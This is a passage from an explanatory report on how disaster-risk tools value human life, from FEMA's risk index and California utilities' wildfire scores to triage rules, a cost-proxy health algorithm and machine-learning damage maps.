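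USGS is developing a successor, PAGER 2.0, with partial funding from the State Department. It is meant to map damaged buildings and social and economic losses by local district, so responders can see where to go as well as how bad the earthquake was. It will draw on building data from the Global Earthquake Model, a foundation that studies earthquake risk. The launch is planned for December 2027, according to Jaiswal's timetable.

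The overall colour may matter more in the new system, because the prototype, which takes about three hours, runs only after PAGER has issued an orange or red alert. If USGS keeps that rule, earthquake A in the table would get a detailed map, but earthquake B, with 99 deaths, would not.

### FEMA's index adds the harms

The National Risk Index covers 18 hazards, from avalanches to winter weather, in every US county and census tract. It is meant for planning rather than warning. Communities can use it in plans and grant applications for protective work, and FEMA uses it to identify the places most in need of protection, as a 2022 law requires.

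FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) defines the expected annual loss from a hazard as what is exposed, multiplied by how often the hazard strikes each year and by the share usually lost when it does. If floods hit a county once every ten years, expose 50,000 people and kill one in 10,000 of them, the expected loss is 0.5 deaths a year. The index uses the same calculation for buildings and, for some hazards, for crops and livestock.

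To add up casualties and economic losses, FEMA counted each death as $11.6 million and each injury as $1.16 million, in January 2022 prices. In a tornado, 100 injuries therefore counted the same as ten deaths. For drought, FEMA included only farm losses, so any deaths counted as zero. It then scored each county by ranking its total against those of all other counties.

The figure has since risen. *Department Coverage* (2026), the methods page of a website that profiles US fire departments, gives $13.7 million per death for the current version of the index, released in December 2025. The website is not FEMA's, but the number is plausible because it matches the Department of Transportation's VSL for 2024, and the current version values buildings and farms in December 2024 dollars, according to FEMA's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index* (2025).

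### Why FEMA stopped scoring each hazard separately

FEMA's first design for the National Risk Index avoided putting a price on life. FEMA analyst Zuzak explains in a presentation, *The National Risk Index*, that it measured each hazard by one kind of harm, either to people or to property. Heat deaths and flood damage are in different units, so the designers scaled each hazard separately, giving its worst county a score of 1, and then added the scores.

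The first design treated all hazards as equally serious, although past losses from hurricanes were more than 8,000 times those from volcanoes. Zuzak compares ten counties under both designs. One had total expected losses of 5,964, nearly all from hurricanes. Another had 615 in the same units, from floods, hail and drought. The first design gave the hurricane county a final score of 0.06 and the other county 0.66, because the other county was close to the national worst for two hazards that do comparatively little harm. The second design, which added the losses before rescaling them, gave the hurricane county 0.59 and the other county 0.04.

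The first design also ignored many deaths. Lightning mostly harms people, so an index that measured it only by property damage would have captured just 15% of the combined losses in Zuzak's figures.

It also did not really avoid putting a price on life. Suppose the worst county for heat has five expected heat deaths a year and the worst for floods has $50 million in expected flood damage. Each scores 1, so a heat death counts as much as $10 million of flood damage. If a new survey doubled the damage figure for the worst flood county, a heat death would count as much as $20 million of flood damage everywhere else, even though no one had changed their view of what a life is worth.

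FEMA replaced this with a fixed figure, at first $7.4 million per death, which people can at least find, even if they dispute it. California's power companies also combine deaths and financial losses in their risk scores, but they assign a far higher value to each life.

### Two counties with the same number of deaths

Adding deaths to dollars makes a ranking depend on house values. Suppose that hazards are expected to kill one person and destroy 100 homes a year in each of two counties. If each home costs $150,000 to rebuild in the first county and $450,000 in the second, the second county ranks higher.

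| | Cheaper homes | Dearer homes |
|---|---|---|
| One expected death | $13.7 million | $13.7 million |
| 100 homes | $15 million | $45 million |
| Expected annual loss | $28.7 million | $58.7 million |

The second county's expected loss is twice as high, although the same number of people die and the same number of families lose their homes. Expected deaths in the first county would have to rise from one to about 3.2 a year for its expected loss to match. If a single earthquake did this harm in each county, PAGER would issue a yellow alert for both.

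The index uses rebuilding costs, which exclude the price of land, so the gap is smaller than it would be with market prices. FEMA also multiplies each county's expected loss by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which rises with social vulnerability and falls with community resilience. If the first county got a factor of 2 and the second 0.5, their totals would be $57.4 million and $29.4 million, and their order would reverse.

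At those extremes, a death counts as $27.4 million in the first county and $6.85 million in the second, though within each county it still counts the same as $13.7 million in damage. Weighting lives unequally across counties seems reasonable for a planning tool, but few people who look up a county's score will know that FEMA chose to do so.

### An index with no planned update

FEMA released the current version of the index in December 2025 and moved it into a broader mapping tool at the same time. The law requires FEMA to review such products at least every five years, but officials said in May 2026 that they had no plan for another update, according to *Disaster Risk* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

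The last update also changed the source of the vulnerability data. A FEMA working group had judged the new source unsuitable in 2022, partly because errors in it could make vulnerable communities look less vulnerable. Vulnerability values changed for more than half of counties. GAO found that FEMA had not checked how this affected the overall risk scores, and recommended that it test for such effects and publish the results whenever it makes a major change.

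The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, rejected that recommendation. It said it had already analysed the change and that an index that will no longer be updated needs no more testing. The second argument is weak because communities can keep using the scores for years.

The value per life should get the same kind of test, which Zuzak's presentation lists as a task still to do. In its loss figures, heat ranks seventh among the hazards by total losses, behind drought and hail, when each death is valued at $7.4 million. At twice that value, with damage unchanged, heat ranks third, behind only hurricanes and floods. A planner who relied on the first ranking might pay for hail-resistant roofs before cooling centres.

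Users can do part of this test because FEMA publishes the losses to people, buildings and farms separately. The fire department website already sorts each department's hazards by expected harm to people alone. That ranking suits a fire chief deciding which rescues to train for, but a county engineer choosing which drains to widen also needs to know the expected flood damage to property.

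## How California's power companies priced lives in wildfire decisions

FEMA's first index scaled each hazard by its worst county, which set an exchange rate between deaths and damage that nobody had chosen. California's large power and gas companies used a similar design for several years to justify spending billions of dollars. Power lines can start wildfires in dry, windy weather. A company can reduce the danger by insulating the lines, burying them or switching them off. Customers pay for this work through their bills, so the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much each company may spend.

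The companies had to rank their safety proposals by a composite score, a weighted sum of different kinds of harm. CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018) set the rules, which the companies had negotiated with consumer advocates and industrial customers.

### Points for deaths, outages and money

A company first chose an upper bound for each kind of harm, usually a little above the worst past disaster. It then used a scaling function to convert each harm into a score from 0 to 100. The simplest function is a straight line, so a harm at half the upper bound scores 50. The company then multiplied each score by a weight and added the results.

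The table applies Southern California Edison's 2022 settings to a hypothetical fire. A customer-minute is one customer without power for one minute.

| Harm | Upper bound | Weight | Hypothetical fire | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 50% | 20 | 20 × 50% = 10 |
| Outages | 2 billion customer-minutes | 25% | 500 million | 25 × 25% = 6.25 |
| Money | $5 billion | 25% | $2 billion | 40 × 25% = 10 |

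The fire scores 26.25 points. The company multiplied the points for an event by the number of such events expected each year to get a yearly risk score. It ranked its projects by dividing the points each project would remove by the project's cost.

Son, Hanes and colleagues (2022) objected in *Staff Proposal on Phase II Rulemaking 20-07-013* that a score like this "lacks any intuitive meaning on its own". The score can show that one project removes more risk per dollar than another, but not whether either is worth its cost.

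### How the score gives $100 million per life

The points do have a dollar value, because money is one of the harms. In Edison's score, 100 deaths earn 50 points, so one death earns half a point. A loss of $5 billion earns 25 points, so half a point is also what the company gives to a loss of $100 million. Henrion (2022), in *Comparing the MAVF and RSE with the proposed Cost-benefit framework*, a paper for the regulator's consultants, gives the general formula:

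value per life = (safety weight ÷ upper bound for deaths) ÷ (money weight ÷ upper bound for losses)

= (50% ÷ 100) ÷ (25% ÷ $5 billion) = $100 million

This is the ratio *a*/*b* from the rescue-team example, with each weight divided by the length of its scale. Henrion found the same value at all four large companies, although their settings differed. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) and Southern California Gas, both owned by Sempra, shared a score.

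| Company | Deaths: bound and weight | Money: bound and weight | Value per life | Value per customer-minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison | 100, 50% | $5 billion, 25% | $100 million | $2.50 |
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | 100, 50% | $5 billion, 25% | $100 million on average | $1.00 |
| Sempra's two companies | 20, 60% | $500 million, 15% | $100 million | About $1.10 at SDG&E |

The companies agreed less about outages. Edison treated one death as equal to 40 million customer-minutes without power, while PG&E treated it as equal to 100 million. That is a day without power for about 28,000 customers at Edison or 69,000 at PG&E.

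Sempra also gave a weight of 2% to "stakeholder satisfaction", which its own experts rated. Since a death added three points to its score, the worst possible satisfaction rating counted as two thirds of a death. The regulator's staff advised Sempra to drop this part of the score because it lacked objective measurements.

### Curves that changed the value of a death

PG&E scored harm on curved scales instead of straight lines. Each extra unit of harm added a tenth as many points below 1% of the upper bound as it did above 10%. With an upper bound of 100 deaths, the first death therefore added a tenth as many points as the fiftieth. PG&E applied the same curve to financial losses, for which the 1% and 10% thresholds were $50 million and $500 million.

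The dollar value of one more death then depended on how many deaths and how much damage the accident already involved. In an accident with no deaths and more than $500 million of damage, deaths added points at the low rate and damage at the high rate, so one more death counted the same as $10 million of damage. With more than ten deaths and less than $50 million of damage, deaths added points at the high rate and damage at the low rate, so one more death counted the same as nearly $1 billion of damage.

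TURN, a group that represents household and small-business customers, called the result irrational. According to CPUC staff, its example was a choice between reducing the deaths in one disaster from 11 to 10 and preventing one death in each of ten small accidents. TURN said that PG&E's curve favoured the first option, which saves one person instead of ten. Henrion's description of the curve implies a result that is little better, with the two options roughly tied.

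PG&E replied that disasters are more uncertain than small accidents and do disproportionate harm to communities. The staff had some sympathy with this because of the social and psychological damage involved. But PG&E could have scored that damage separately, without valuing each life more when many people die together.

Edison had earlier used a curve that bent the other way, so that each additional death counted for less. A review by consultants, published by CPUC (2022), put the curve's average value per death at $500 million for one death and $50 million for 100. The hundredth death added only about $25 million. Edison's curve resembles the numbness to large death tolls that Slovic described, while PG&E's resembles the Dutch rule for hazardous plants. The consultants asked whose attitude to risk the curves should represent, since none of the companies had reported surveying its customers.

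### Why a 40% minimum for safety failed

The 2018 rules required a weight of at least 40% on safety unless a company could justify less. A weight means little without the upper bound used with it, so this minimum did not guarantee that lives came first.

Suppose a score covers only deaths and money, with upper bounds of 100 deaths and $5 billion and a weight of 50% on each. This values a life at $50 million. The company then discovers that an accident could cost $10 billion, so it doubles the upper bound for money. To keep the value of a life at $50 million, it must cut the safety weight to 33.3%, which is below the 40% minimum. If it sets the weight at 40% instead, the value rises to $66.7 million, even though the company's view of what a life is worth hasn't changed.

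The rule did not prevent low values either. A company could comply by putting 40% of the weight on a scale running to 1,000 deaths and 60% on a scale running to $1 billion, which would value a life at $667,000. A minimum value per life would have done what the regulator apparently wanted.

### From TURN's protest to the federal figure

TURN and Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a citizens' group that works on wildfire, found the figure of $100 million per life in PG&E's 2020 filing, and the regulator's staff confirmed it that November. TURN then derived the same figure from Sempra's settings in its *Protest of The Utility Reform Network* (2021). It pointed out that Sempra's score made it worth spending $1 million a year to cut the chance of a single death by one percentage point. Federal agencies would have spent about $100,000 for the same reduction.

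SDG&E said in *Mussey Grade Road Alliance Data Request MGRA-DR-008* (2021) that it had not designed its framework to imply a value of life, and that the rules did not require one. Both statements may be true, but they don't change the rate at which the framework's score traded deaths against dollars.

CPUC's *Staff Evaluation Report on SDG&E's and SoCalGas' Risk Assessment and Mitigation Phase* (2021) confirmed TURN's calculation. TURN had suggested raising the upper bound from 20 deaths to 200, which would lower the value to $10 million. The staff thought 200 too high, because the deadliest fire caused by California's power lines, the 2018 Camp Fire, killed about 85 people. Using a bound of 100 deaths and a safety weight of 40% instead would give $13 million. Most of the reduction came from the higher bound, which divided the value by five, while the lower weight cut it by a third.

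In 2022, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) proposed replacing the points in the old risk score with dollars. Their workshop slides listed objections, including "Discomfort with placing a dollar value on human life". According to the CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022), Southern California Edison said that pricing life raised ethical issues and that the value of a statistical life (VSL) did not reflect how it made business decisions. The commission replied that the old score already priced lives, and that stating a VSL would only make the price visible.

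That reply counts against the $100 million per life that Edison had been using, but it does not show that the federal figure is right for wildfires. People in a forest town face a larger risk from their power company's lines than the small risks used to estimate the value of a statistical life, and the company's other customers pay most of the cost of reducing it.

The December 2022 decision required companies to use the Department of Transportation's VSL, which was $11.8 million for 2021. A company may use another figure within the Department of Health and Human Services' published range of $5.4 million to $17.5 million if it justifies the choice and shows how the results would differ. The commission also dropped the 40% minimum. Companies must now rank projects by dollars of benefit per dollar of cost, although they can still give other reasons for choosing a project.

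Under Edison's old values, the 20 deaths in the hypothetical fire accounted for $2 billion of the $5.25 billion total, or 38%. With a VSL of $11.8 million and nothing else changed, they account for $236 million, or 7% of the new total, while the outages account for $1.25 billion, more than five times as much. A company that adopts a lower value per life therefore needs a much better estimate of what outages cost.

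### Whether profit explains the high value

California's power companies earn a return for shareholders on the equipment they build, but not on most of their running costs. A high value per life can make expensive construction look worthwhile. Tom Long, who wrote TURN's protest, told Voice of San Diego, a local news site, that companies were "goldplating" the system for profit. A spokesperson for the regulator agreed that an inflated value could help justify costly projects. SDG&E said it does not view safety "through a financial lens".

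SDG&E's plan to bury 605 miles of line shows how the incentive could work. The plan costs $1.9 billion, or about $3.1 million a mile. Suppose fires from an ordinary line would kill 0.1 people per mile over its lifetime. Burying the line would prevent all of these deaths, while insulating it would prevent two thirds of them at a quarter of the cost.

| Per mile | Insulate | Bury |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.78 million | $3.1 million |
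| Expected deaths prevented | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| Net benefit at $100 million per life | $5.9 million | $6.9 million |
| Net benefit at $13.7 million per life | $0.1 million | −$1.7 million |

Burying power lines instead of insulating them costs an extra $2.3 million and prevents 0.033 more deaths, or about $70 million per death prevented. Burial, the more profitable option, is therefore the better choice if a life is valued at $100 million, but insulation is better at the lower federal figure.

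However, the old rules ranked projects by points per dollar. In this example, insulating the line earns almost three times as many points per dollar as burying it, whatever value is placed on a life. A company that wanted to bury the line would have had to justify it on other grounds. The high value placed on a life would have helped the company more when it compared safety projects with projects that mainly prevented outages.

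There is also little evidence that anyone chose $100 million for profit. Sempra's very different settings are unlikely to have produced the same round number as PG&E's by chance, so somebody may have checked the figure or copied it. But PG&E indicated that the 40% rule had contributed to its high value, and the recent Camp Fire gave the company other reasons to put a high price on deaths. Mussey Grade Road Alliance also argued that PG&E's models underestimated extreme fires. If expected deaths were really five times the estimate, a nominal $100 million per life was in effect $20 million.

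The regulator had reason to worry about the incentive, even without proof of a motive. In 2016 it had ordered companies to keep shareholders' interests out of their risk models, and its staff questioned whether PG&E's aversion to disasters complied with that order. The regulator later cut SDG&E's programme for burying power lines to $618 million and about 140 miles. It said it did so because fire risk had fallen considerably over 15 years, so the cut is not evidence that the new value per life changed the outcome.

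### The rules in 2026

PG&E was scheduled to use the dollar method first, in its 2024 filing, followed by Sempra's companies in 2025 and Edison in 2026. In August 2025 the CPUC adopted its last set of changes and closed the case. It now requires companies to show both the average loss from each kind of accident and the range of possible losses, with probabilities.

Companies can still use a curve that gives extra weight to disasters, but since the 2025 decision they must also supply results without one, because a curve can bring the old value back. If a company multiplied the whole dollar loss from a disaster by seven, a death would still count the same as $13.7 million of damage. But the company would be willing to spend about $96 million of its customers' money to prevent that death, which an auditor who looked only at the VSL would miss.

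Illness from smoke is a bigger gap. Son and colleagues warned that the federal figure suits it less well than deaths from flames, and asked companies for their own estimates. Mussey Grade Road Alliance argues that smoke may do more harm to health than the fires themselves. SDG&E had already tried a crude proxy, described in its *Mussey Grade Road Alliance Data Request MGRA-DR-003* (2021), that counted 20,000 burned acres as one death. At that rate, the Camp Fire's 153,000 acres would add between seven and eight deaths to its toll.

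### Cutting the power to prevent a fire

Burying power lines takes years. In the meantime, a company can use a preventive power shutoff, cutting electricity in dangerous weather so that the lines cannot start a fire.

PG&E begins with weather forecasts for small squares of land. One machine-learning model, trained on records of outages, estimates how likely the wind is to damage a line and start a fire. Another, trained on past fires, estimates how likely a fire would be to grow out of control. PG&E combines the two probabilities and considers a shutoff where the result passes a threshold. Edison has used wind speeds as triggers, such as sustained winds of 31 miles an hour or gusts of 46, with higher limits for insulated lines. Managers make the final decision.

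In November 2018 PG&E warned customers near the town of Paradise that it might cut their power, then decided the weather did not justify it. The Camp Fire started that morning. The shutoff would probably not have prevented the fire, because PG&E's programme did not then cover the high-voltage line that failed. The choice of which lines a system may switch off can therefore matter as much as the threshold for switching them off.

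After a shutoff, companies must explain to the regulator why they thought the benefits outweighed the harm. They also report damage that crews find before turning the power back on. A branch lying across a dead line is good evidence that the line might have sparked, but much weaker evidence that the spark would have become a deadly fire. Counting such branches as prevented disasters therefore makes shutoffs look better than they are.

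### Fire harm against outage harm

SDG&E's 2021 filing was the first of its kind to score shutoffs as a danger in their own right. The regulator's staff report gives these figures:

| | Events per year | Points per event | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 21.2 | 556 | 11,768 |
| Shutoffs | 4 | 1,173 | 4,691 |

SDG&E thus scored an average shutoff as more than twice as harmful as an average fire started by its equipment, and most of those fires stay small. The yearly totals of 11,768 for fires and 4,691 for shutoffs don't show whether shutoffs were worthwhile. SDG&E was already using shutoffs in 2020, the year the fire score describes, so the score measures the harm that remained, not the harm that shutoffs prevented.

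By these figures, shutoffs were worthwhile if the yearly fire score would have been more than 4,691 points (40%) higher without them. That equals about two extra average fires for each shutoff. Since shutoffs take place on days when a fire could become a disaster, preventing a fraction of one very large fire could be enough.

The cost-loss rule from flood warnings applies to a single shutoff decision, with the outage as the cost of protective action. Suppose a shutoff would leave 50,000 customers without power for 24 hours, or 72 million customer-minutes, and a catastrophic fire would kill 20 people and destroy $2 billion of property. The table shows how likely such a fire must be before the company should cut the power.

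| Value per customer-minute | At $100 million per life | At $13.7 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (PG&E's old value) | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| $2.50 (Edison's old value) | 4.5% | 7.9% |

In this example, the disagreement over outages changes the threshold more than the sevenfold difference in the value per life does. Yet the outage values were examined less carefully. Edison's value implied that a day without power costs an average customer $3,600, and Son and colleagues said they had no way to tell whether either company's figure was reasonable.

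The 2022 decision replaced these values with a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculator that distinguishes between homes, shops and factories and accounts for the length of an outage. But the calculator was not accurate for outages longer than 16 hours, and many shutoffs last longer. It also did not distinguish an outage with a day's notice from one without. The commission acknowledged these limits and postponed deciding how to value shutoffs properly.

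### People who need power to stay alive

Outages can also kill. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, roughly one for every 90,000 residents. Planned outages in a California autumn may be less dangerous, but they probably still cause some deaths.

If the hypothetical shutoff would kill one person on average and outages are valued at $1 per customer-minute, the threshold becomes 3.8% at $13.7 million per life and 4.3% at $100 million. A higher value per life now makes the company less willing to cut the power, whereas in the table it makes the company more willing. Even if the company considered only deaths, it should cut the power only if a fire that kills 20 people was more than 5% likely.

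Power shutoffs mainly endanger people who use ventilators, oxygen machines and other powered medical equipment at home. A count of customer-minutes gives an hour without power in such a home the same weight as an hour in an empty holiday house. California's Medical Baseline programme offers these customers cheaper electricity and extra warnings, but only if they enrol. The regulator found that in three shutoffs in October 2019, PG&E gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers and about 1,100 Medical Baseline customers.

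During one of those shutoffs, a man in Pollock Pines who depended on oxygen died about 12 minutes after his power went off. The coroner gave heart disease as the cause. The case shows why deaths from outages are hard to count. An outage may hasten a death that officials attribute to an existing illness, whereas they can usually identify the people who died in a wildfire. A system trained on official death counts would therefore tend to underestimate the harm from shutoffs.

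Reducing that harm can cost less than debating the threshold. Suppose that 1,000 of the 50,000 customers rely on medical equipment, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the shutoff. Giving each of them a $3,000 battery would cost $3 million. If the batteries worked, they would prevent one expected death in the first shutoff, at less than a quarter of the federal VSL, and would make later shutoffs less dangerous for these customers too.

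### Who pays for each kind of harm

California courts can hold a power company liable for property that its equipment burns even if the company was not negligent. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing tens of billions of dollars in fire claims, and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire. A state fund financed by customers and shareholders has since covered part of the cost of large fires, though a company that acted imprudently may have to repay it.

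Customers who lose power have much less protection. In 2023 California's Supreme Court blocked a class action that sought $2.5 billion from PG&E for the 2019 shutoffs. The plaintiffs argued that the shutoffs were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its lines. The court held that such a claim would interfere with the regulator's supervision of shutoffs.

This difference gives companies a reason to cut the power too readily. If the hypothetical shutoff cost the company $5 of lost sales per customer, or $250,000 in all, and the fire would cost it $2 billion in claims, a shutoff would save it money on average whenever the chance of a fire exceeded 1 in 8,000. That threshold is about 250 times lower than the 3.2% calculated by including customers' losses and valuing a life at $13.7 million. An outsider who inferred a high value per life from such a low threshold would be wrong, because the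 threshold would result from the company's fear of lawsuits.

The regulator can also penalise companies over shutoffs. In 2021 it penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of the 2019 shutoffs, although PG&E had already credited $86 million of that to customers' bills. The penalty was for failures such as missing notices and a crashed website, so it gave PG&E a reason to run shutoffs better but not necessarily to order fewer of them.

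## Ranking people, calls and damaged places after a disaster

California's power companies put a dollar value on deaths before any fire started, but the triage rules that medics use at a train crash or a collapsed building don't involve money. The best-known rules rely on what a medic can see and feel in about a minute.

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in California developed in 1983, works like this:

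1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag and waits.
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the medic opens the airway. A casualty who then breathes gets a red tag, for immediate treatment. One who still does not gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help.
3. A casualty taking more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. So does one with no pulse at the wrist.
5. So does one who cannot follow a simple command. Everybody left gets a yellow tag, for treatment that can wait.

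SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport), a US triage rule from 2008, adds a question about resources. Medics first stop heavy bleeding and open airways. They then ask whether each badly hurt casualty is likely to survive with the resources at hand. Medics label those who are unlikely to survive "expectant" and treat them only after the others.

The same injury can therefore put a patient in either group. Suppose a crushed patient needs three hours of surgery and would then have a 60% chance of living. On an ordinary night, the patient goes straight to surgery. After an explosion, three other patients may each need one hour with the same surgeon, which would give each of them a 90% chance of living. Treating those three saves 2.7 people on average, compared with 0.6 for treating the crushed patient, who therefore waits and probably dies.

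That sum doesn't include dollars, but it depends on an earlier budget decision about how many surgeons to employ. If a second team would cost $3 million a year and save one life every two years, a county that refuses to pay for it values a life at no more than $6 million.

### Memorial Medical Center after Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and Memorial Medical Center lost its mains power and then its generators. In *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009), the physician and journalist Sheri Fink reconstructed how the staff ranked patients for the few boats and helicopters. At an early meeting, doctors put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last. Later the staff sorted patients into three groups, in which those who could sit up or walk went first, and the sickest and those with do-not-resuscitate orders went last.

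START would have given many of the sickest patients a red tag. The staff reversed the order because carrying one bedridden patient through a dark building took many people and a lot of time. Suppose ten patients could walk out in the time it took to carry one bedridden patient, who had a 50% chance of dying if left behind. Moving the walkers first would save more lives only if each had more than a 5% chance of dying in the building. The doctors had no way to measure either risk.

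Using do-not-resuscitate orders to rank patients is harder to defend. Such an order records that a patient does not want staff to restart a stopped heart. It is a poor guide to whether the patient would survive a helicopter flight, and it does not mean the patient wants to leave last. One doctor told Fink he had assumed that these patients would not want to be saved at the expense of others, although the orders recorded no such wish.

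Recovery teams later found 45 bodies at the hospital. The authorities arrested a doctor and two nurses on suspicion of killing patients with injections of sedatives and painkillers, but a grand jury declined to indict the doctor. The ranking had determined which patients were still in the building in the last hours.

### When cost stands in for need

Doctors at Memorial ranked patients by a form in their files instead of by their prospects. Machine-learning developers do something similar when they choose a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the harm that matters. If the label is a sum of money, economic value influences a ranking that was supposed to be based on need.

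The best-documented case comes from ordinary healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It gave each patient a risk score, which predicted how much their care would cost in the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates.

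Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, although the software scored them as equally needy. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had more trouble getting it. The software therefore scored patients as healthier when they had only received less treatment. Choosing equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of the automatic candidates from 17.7% to 46.5%.

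The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An audit that only compared predicted costs with actual ones would have passed it.

Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer, which found the same bias among 3.7 million of its own patients. Changing the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, telling the company to investigate and to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

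A disaster agency could easily repeat the mistake. If it trained a model on past insurance claims to predict which streets need help, it would send less help to uninsured households, because they make no claims.

### What a damage map measures

After a hurricane or earthquake, an agency needs to know where to look first. *HASTE* (2026), which describes a platform for mapping damage from satellite images, explains that aid organisations decide within hours where to send search-and-rescue teams, and that they rely on knowing which neighbourhoods suffered the worst damage. Several machine-learning systems now produce such maps. Most learn from images in which people have labelled each building using the Joint Damage Scale:

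| Label | What annotators look for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of flooding, burning or structural damage |
| Minor damage | Missing roof tiles, slight burns, or some water around the building |
| Major damage | A partly collapsed wall or roof, or water or mud all around the building |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse, or a building under water or no longer there |

Nothing in the table refers to people, so a house with a family in the attic gets the same label as an empty garage if the water around them looks the same. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) notes that flood labels depend on a building's surroundings. Deep water around a block of flats may threaten only the ground floor, while shallow water can kill someone in a basement. *xBD* (2019), which introduced the scale, warned that the scale was not an authoritative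 rating of damage.

Texas A&M University's CLARKE system applies this scale to drone images. For its training data, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings from ten disasters. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that high school students helped with the labelling. CLARKE assigns a damage level to every pixel, then adds up the pixels inside each building's outline, which it takes from an existing map. Emergency managers receive a coloured map and a spreadsheet of addresses.

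Building damage labels are uncertain. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings after three US hurricanes. At least 29% of the buildings got different labels, and the satellite labels usually showed less damage. Among buildings labelled "major damage" from drone images, more than twice as many got "no damage" or "minor damage" from satellite images as got "major damage". The researchers had no ground inspections, so either or both sets of labels could be wrong. They also describe how, after Hurricane Laura in Louisiana, people mislabelled drone images and owners lost repairable houses.

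Florida's response team used the system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and that researchers checked the results before passing them on. In earlier tests on disasters absent from its training data, the model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. For a label such as "destroyed", F1 combines the share of destroyed buildings that the model finds with the share of its "destroyed" labels that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all the labels.

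In a training exercise in May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri photographed 320 buildings, and the system scored much higher, at 0.834 on a version of F1 that equals the share of buildings labelled correctly. Only 31 of the buildings were damaged, however, so marking every building as undamaged could have scored up to 0.90. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the system's building assessment is mature, though the researchers also say that the exercise tested the workflow better than it tested the model.

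They judge the system's road assessment not ready for use. It marked 35% of the road length as damaged when only about 5% was. Such an error could send an ambulance on a long detour around an open road.

In one of their examples, the map of building outlines showed a large apartment complex as a single building. A manager who counted damaged buildings would have given it the same weight as one bungalow, even though more people could have been in danger in the complex.

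### A dear, empty district and a cheap, crowded one

A damage map does not contain prices, but an agency can easily estimate losses by multiplying each building's damage level by its value. Suppose a hurricane hits two districts, the agency has one search team, and everyone inside a badly damaged building has a 1% chance of dying unless the team comes today.

| | Dear district | Cheap district |
|---|---|---|
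| Badly damaged buildings | 100 holiday homes | 60 small apartment blocks |
| Repair cost per building | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Total repair cost | $60 million | $9 million |
| People inside | 20 | 1,200 |
| Expected deaths without the team | 0.2 | 12 |

If the agency ranks the districts by repair cost, the team goes to the holiday homes, and 11.8 more people die on average than if it had gone to the apartments. Ranking by the number of damaged buildings gives the same result, even though it involves no prices.

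The agency does not get $51 million in return for those lives, because a search team cannot undo the damage the storm has already done. If the team could prevent further losses equal to 5% of the repair cost, for example by covering open roofs, it would save $3 million among the holiday homes and $450,000 among the apartments. An agency that chooses the holiday homes therefore gives up 11.8 expected lives to save an extra $2.55 million, which implies a value of at most $216,000 per life.

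Under a formula that explicitly valued each life at $13.7 million, the team would have gone to the apartments. The label is at fault because repair cost measures damage already done, and the agency needs to know what the team can still save.

A better ranking would multiply the number of people in each building by their chance of being trapped and by the chance that a team could save them. Occupancy is hard to estimate, since a census records where people usually live rather than where they were when the storm came. Even a poor estimate would be good enough in this example, because the apartments would still have three times as many expected deaths if 95% of their residents had evacuated and everyone in the holiday homes had stayed.

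### Half right within a day

Emergency managers seem less worried about accuracy than researchers expected. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* describes tabletop exercises in which managers in Florida discussed an imaginary disaster. They were open to using information that was 50% accurate if they could have it within a day. When the developers trained 91 practitioners to use their system, the practitioners asked only one question about how well the model performed.

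It can be sensible to prefer a rough early map to a perfect later one. Suppose that 100 people are trapped and that 30% of those still alive die each day. If the agency waits two days for a perfect map, it saves 49 people. If it gets a rough map after one day that locates 50 of the 100, it saves the 35 of them who are still alive. It then uses the perfect map the next day to save about 25 of the others, for a total of 60. Even if false leads from the rough map delayed the second group's rescue by another day, the agency would save 52.

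But "50% accurate" doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a map makes. If 100 of 1,000 buildings have people trapped inside, a map that flags all 100 and wrongly flags 500 others is 50% accurate, and teams that follow it search 600 buildings and reach everyone. A map that misses all 100 and wrongly flags 400 others is also 50% accurate, but teams that follow it search 400 buildings and find nobody.

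The managers' answer therefore shows how they weigh delay against errors in general, but we learn little from it about how they weigh a missed collapse against a wasted search, which is the comparison that sets a value per life. The exercise also put nobody in danger, and the account of it comes from Thomas Manzini, who helped develop the system. It would be more useful to ask managers how many empty buildings they would search to find one more that was occupied.

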